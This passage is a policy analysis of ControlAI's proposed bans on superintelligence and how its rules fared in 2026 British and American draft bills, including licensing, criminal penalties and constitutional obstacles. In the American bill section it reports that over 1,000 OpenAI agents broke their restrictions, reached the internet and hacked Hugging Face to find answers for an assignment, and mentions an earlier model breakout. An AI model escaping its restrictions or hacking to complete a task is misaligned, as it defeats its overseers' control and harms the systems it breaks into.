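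ControlAI's later submission to the White House, in March 2025, is stricter than A Narrow Path. In it, ControlAI said that no person, company or government should seek to develop superintelligent systems. Its list of prohibitions omits the 20-year limit and gives no other date or condition for lifting this ban, so the ban reads as permanent.

Other proposals do include a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would last until AI development can proceed without the risks it lists, such as human extinction and misuse. A public statement in October 2025 called for prohibiting superintelligence at least until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Both conditions are vague, but in year 21 a government could at least debate whether they had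 been met.

ControlAI should choose between a permanent ban and a conditional one, because they require different things from Phase 2. Under a permanent ban, the science only has to show that a system is safely below the line. To end a conditional ban, it would have to show that people can control a system above the line, where the theory has no observations to support it.

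## What happened to these rules in draft laws?

By late September 2026, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the British one. Neither bill keeps the rule that a developer must show in advance what its system will not do, and the British bill also drops the licensing requirement.

### From plan to campaign

The first step in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI took the policies from *A Narrow Path* and kept those that a single country could adopt. Its 2025 briefs therefore include the bans, the safety cases and the licences, but not the joint laboratory.

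The second step went quickly. Miotti reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (March 2026) that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 125 British parliamentarians who had signed the group's statement by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures.

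But their signatures are weak evidence that they support the plan's rules. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks Britain for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not mention a ban, a licence or a safety case, so a member who wanted only compulsory testing could sign it.

### The British bill

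ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the group drafted the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) also names ControlAI as the drafter. Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. He had already signed the campaign statement and tabled ControlAI's "kill switch" amendment.

ControlAI's bill makes it a crime to set out to develop a superintelligence or to recklessly risk doing so. Unlike the 2025 brief, it doesn't require developers to have a safety case or to get a licence before they train a large model. An individual who commits the offence can go to prison for life. A court can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £100 billion could therefore pay £10 billion, plus about £14 million for each day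 the offence continues. The court must also confiscate the model and, unless investigators need it, order its destruction.

Criminal law is weak here because it usually acts after the harm and because the prosecution has to prove its case. The bill addresses the first weakness by letting the Home Secretary order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if a model's dangerous skills are approaching a level that threatens national security. The Home Secretary can do this even if the developer hasn't broken any rules.

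The bill deals with the second by moving part of the burden of proof back to the developer. It names four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. If a developer's work materially improves one of them, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence. The prosecution still has to show that the developer ignored this risk or took it unreasonably. Showing that the developer broke the official precautions in a way connected with the risk is enough to prove this, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

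These precautions are the bill's closest equivalent to the rule on bounded systems. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the precursor skills during training, and manage other skills that carry over to the precursor skills, as programming carries over to hacking. Before prescribing any of these precautions, the Home Secretary must describe the threats to Parliament in a document, explain how each precaution reduces them, and argue that the precautions together provide reasonable assurance. The document resembles a safety case, except that the government writes it for the whole industry. A developer that follows the precautions does not have to show in advance what its own model will not do.

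Inspectors could test the model themselves, though, and forbid the company from watching the tests or recording the results. This improves on the briefs, because a company that never sees the test cannot train its next model to pass it.

Part of the compute licence also survives. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose. Suppliers of any size would have to report suspected offences.

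The 2025 brief put the regulator under the department that promotes the AI industry. The bill instead gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement to another public body. The Home Office has less reason to be lenient with AI companies. But a minister would decide when to stop a project, so this is further from the politically independent regulator that the 2024 plan proposed.

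The focus on security also explains the unusual definition of superintelligence as AI that could overpower or evade the authorities. In July, Sobel described such a system in PoliticsHome as a "threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon a country could use.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. ControlAI's part in it is unclear and may be small. The Direct Institutional Plan mentions a draft bill for the United States without identifying it. On the page about its American work, ControlAI claims to have given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, but does not claim a role in this bill. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention the group.

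The briefings may have influenced the sponsors, but that is not enough to credit ControlAI with the text. ControlAI also disagrees with Sanders about data centres. It opposes moratoriums on building them, whereas Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as allied against them with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

Sanders and Casar justify the bill mainly with recent failures of control. Their chief example is from July 2026, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions. According to Axios, the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. The sponsors say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Miotti's example of a breakout in 2024 was a single model that stayed on its server.

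The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. ControlAI's training licence uses the same threshold, but the European Union's AI Act does too, so the match is not evidence that the sponsors borrowed from ControlAI.

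The charter resembles a licence, but the end of the pause depends on staffing and paperwork, not on discoveries about AI. The pause could last indefinitely if Congress refused to fund the department. It could also end within a year or two if the department hired quickly and wrote lenient rules, with developers no better able to predict their models than before.

Accounts of the bill's definition differ on whether a system must outperform people or only match them. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan describes a system that beats people at most tasks. If matching people is enough, the ban would probably cover the transformative AI that A Narrow Path proposes building in its last phase, since a system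 that automates much human labour has to be about as good as people at a broad range of tasks. Under either wording, a system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a test close to the British one.

### What survived

| Rule | ControlAI, 2024–25 | British bill, 2026 | American bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that surpasses people at general tasks | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
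| AI improving AI | Banned | Banned if AI does much of the research with material autonomy | Banned, as a trait that could lead to superintelligence |
| Breaking out | Banned | No separate ban, but precautions against better hacking | No separate ban reported, but hacking is a forbidden trait |
| Bounded systems | The developer must justify its system in advance | The government must justify its precautions | The new department would write rules and review models |
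| Licences | For training, computing facilities and applications | None | A charter for advanced AI, after the pause |
| When the limits end | After at least 20 years in the 2024 plan; no date in the briefs | No date or condition | Never for the ban; the pause ends once the department is ready |

The ban on self-improvement is the best-preserved rule. Both bills contain it, although an early critic of A Narrow Path expected governments to find it too unpopular to adopt. In 2024, the plan relied mostly on other rules to prevent superintelligence, but violating the ban on it is now the main offence.

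Both bills also keep the aim of an international agreement. The British bill requires the government to seek a worldwide ban and to host or co-host ministerial meetings about it twice a year. The American bill would make such agreements national policy. Neither bill discusses the plan's proposals for a commission or a joint laboratory. The American sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which resembles the 2024 plan's power to dissolve companies.

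The most serious loss is the rule on bounded systems, because it was the only one that required developers to stop when they didn't know what a model would be able to do. Under the British bill, a developer who has no idea what its next model will be able to do may still train it, provided that it takes the precautions and the risk seems reasonable. ControlAI's campaign page calls for a "surgical" bill, and a short list of crimes is easier to explain to a busy MP than a system of safety cases. Dropping the rule also avoids a practical problem, since nobody could yet satisfy it for the strongest general models.

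### Do the definitions cover AI already in use?

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, that the Sanders–Casar bill would make today's AI illegal. The bill lists six "precursor" traits, which it treats as possible steps towards superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has one or more of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

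When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. If they are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

The criticism seems mostly right. A court could decide that a model which writes code for researchers does not automate "the process" of research, but that defence is harder to make for the hacking trait. The word "possess" makes the problem worse, because a student who has downloaded a capable open model could become a criminal, although the sponsors are clearly more worried about large companies.

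The sponsors may not consider this a mistake. Casar said in September that AI models had already become too powerful to control properly, and that Congress should immediately ban such systems. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the owner of an existing model might be able to keep a weakened version. This is only a partial answer, because developers can hardly remove the ability to hack from a model that is good at programming. Eight days before Schlangen's article, an interviewer asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, and he pointed to the bill. According to Schlangen, the bill uses that term once and never defines it.

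The British bill has a milder version of the problem. It permits people to keep using today's models unless one of them counts as a superintelligence, and focuses on activities that materially improve the precursor skills. It does not define the baseline for improvement. A new model starts with random parameters and no skills, so any hacking ability it gains in training is an improvement on its starting point. If the comparison is instead with the best models already on sale, a developer could lawfully build many more systems. The Home Secretary could set thresholds by regulation, but a court would not have to treat them as conclusive.

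The precursor skill of acquiring money may be the worst drafted. It covers any AI system that can independently control financial assets or earn enough revenue to buy services or hire staff. That would seem to include an automated trading system at a London investment fund. The bill counts work designed to improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, and a good motive is no defence. ControlAI surely does not want to imprison fund managers for improving such a system, so it should limit this skill to systems that acquire money without their owner's authority.

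### Licensing and the American constitution

A British court can declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it cannot strike the Act down. To account for a possible conflict, ControlAI's drafters excluded protected speech from their definition of manipulation. In the United States, a company could ask a court to strike down a licensing law.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of that risk. It concludes that licensing can be lawful, but it also describes several obstacles. The conclusion comes from a side sympathetic to licensing, since Scher works at MIRI, which wants AI development halted.

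The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and software is partly speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and challenged a rule that required a licence to export it. A district court agreed that the program's source code was expression. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than communicating with people. The Supreme Court never ruled on the matter. Mark and Scher infer that the constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model, which researchers read and discuss, but not its parameters, which hardly anyone could read. They think it also protects what people write with a model's help.

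If a court treated the release of a model as speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official agrees. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept such a licence if it comes with proper procedures. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to stop a film had to decide quickly, go to court and prove that the Constitution did not protect the film. The Court has since relaxed these conditions for permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say.

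These conditions would conflict with ControlAI's briefs, which put the burden of proof on the developer. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon also depends on the content of what the model writes. If courts applied *Freedman*, the regulator would have to prove that a system is dangerous, and A Narrow Path would lose its presumption that systems are unsafe until shown to be safe. The open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would be vulnerable too, because a censor may hold up speech only for a short, fixed time. Both proposals are much more likely to survive a legal challenge if courts agree that parameters are not speech.

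Keeping research secret would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order not to publish a scientific result as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A discovery that might help someone build superintelligence in ten years would be hard to present as an immediate threat. This problem affects Barnett's suggestion that governments restrict AI research more than it affects ControlAI's own rules.

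Congress would also have to create the licences itself. Under American courts' major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, so an existing department could not start licensing AI under its general powers. In its American brief, ControlAI asks for a new statute, and the Sanders–Casar bill would be one.

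Even with a statute, an American agency can be slow to change its rules. It normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, and companies can then challenge the result in court. Mark and Scher warn that this may be too slow for AI. If the regulator needs two years to lower a compute threshold and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a threshold that was right when proposed will be nine times too high when it takes effect. Congress could reduce the delay by passing a law that lowers the threshold automatically each year.

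Mark and Scher worry less about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. They advise lawmakers to specify what a licence entitles a company to and from what date. The company could then expect a hearing before it lost the licence. Courts usually let officials act first in an emergency if a hearing follows soon afterwards, so ControlAI's shutdown orders could probably survive a legal challenge if the law added a prompt hearing afterwards.

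### Support, opposition and prospects

Three days after Sobel introduced the British bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to support it. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The letter is better evidence of support than the campaign statement because its signatories endorsed a particular law, but they make up only about one in 20 members of the two houses.

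The government refused, calling the bill the wrong approach. Ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Labour had earlier promised binding rules for the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained in December that no such bill had appeared after more than a year. Pressure continued the following October, when Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru planned to call for restrictions in a Commons debate, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

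Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but doesn't guarantee time for later debates. Parliament set the second reading for Friday 13 November. Such bills come late in the day's business, and when time runs out a single MP can block one by calling "object". Without the government's help, the bill has almost no chance of becoming law.

The American bill is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce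 it.

In the November interview, Casar proposed a smaller version for the new Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. To define recursive self-improvement, its drafters could start from the British test of material autonomy, once they have closed the loophole for approval in name only.
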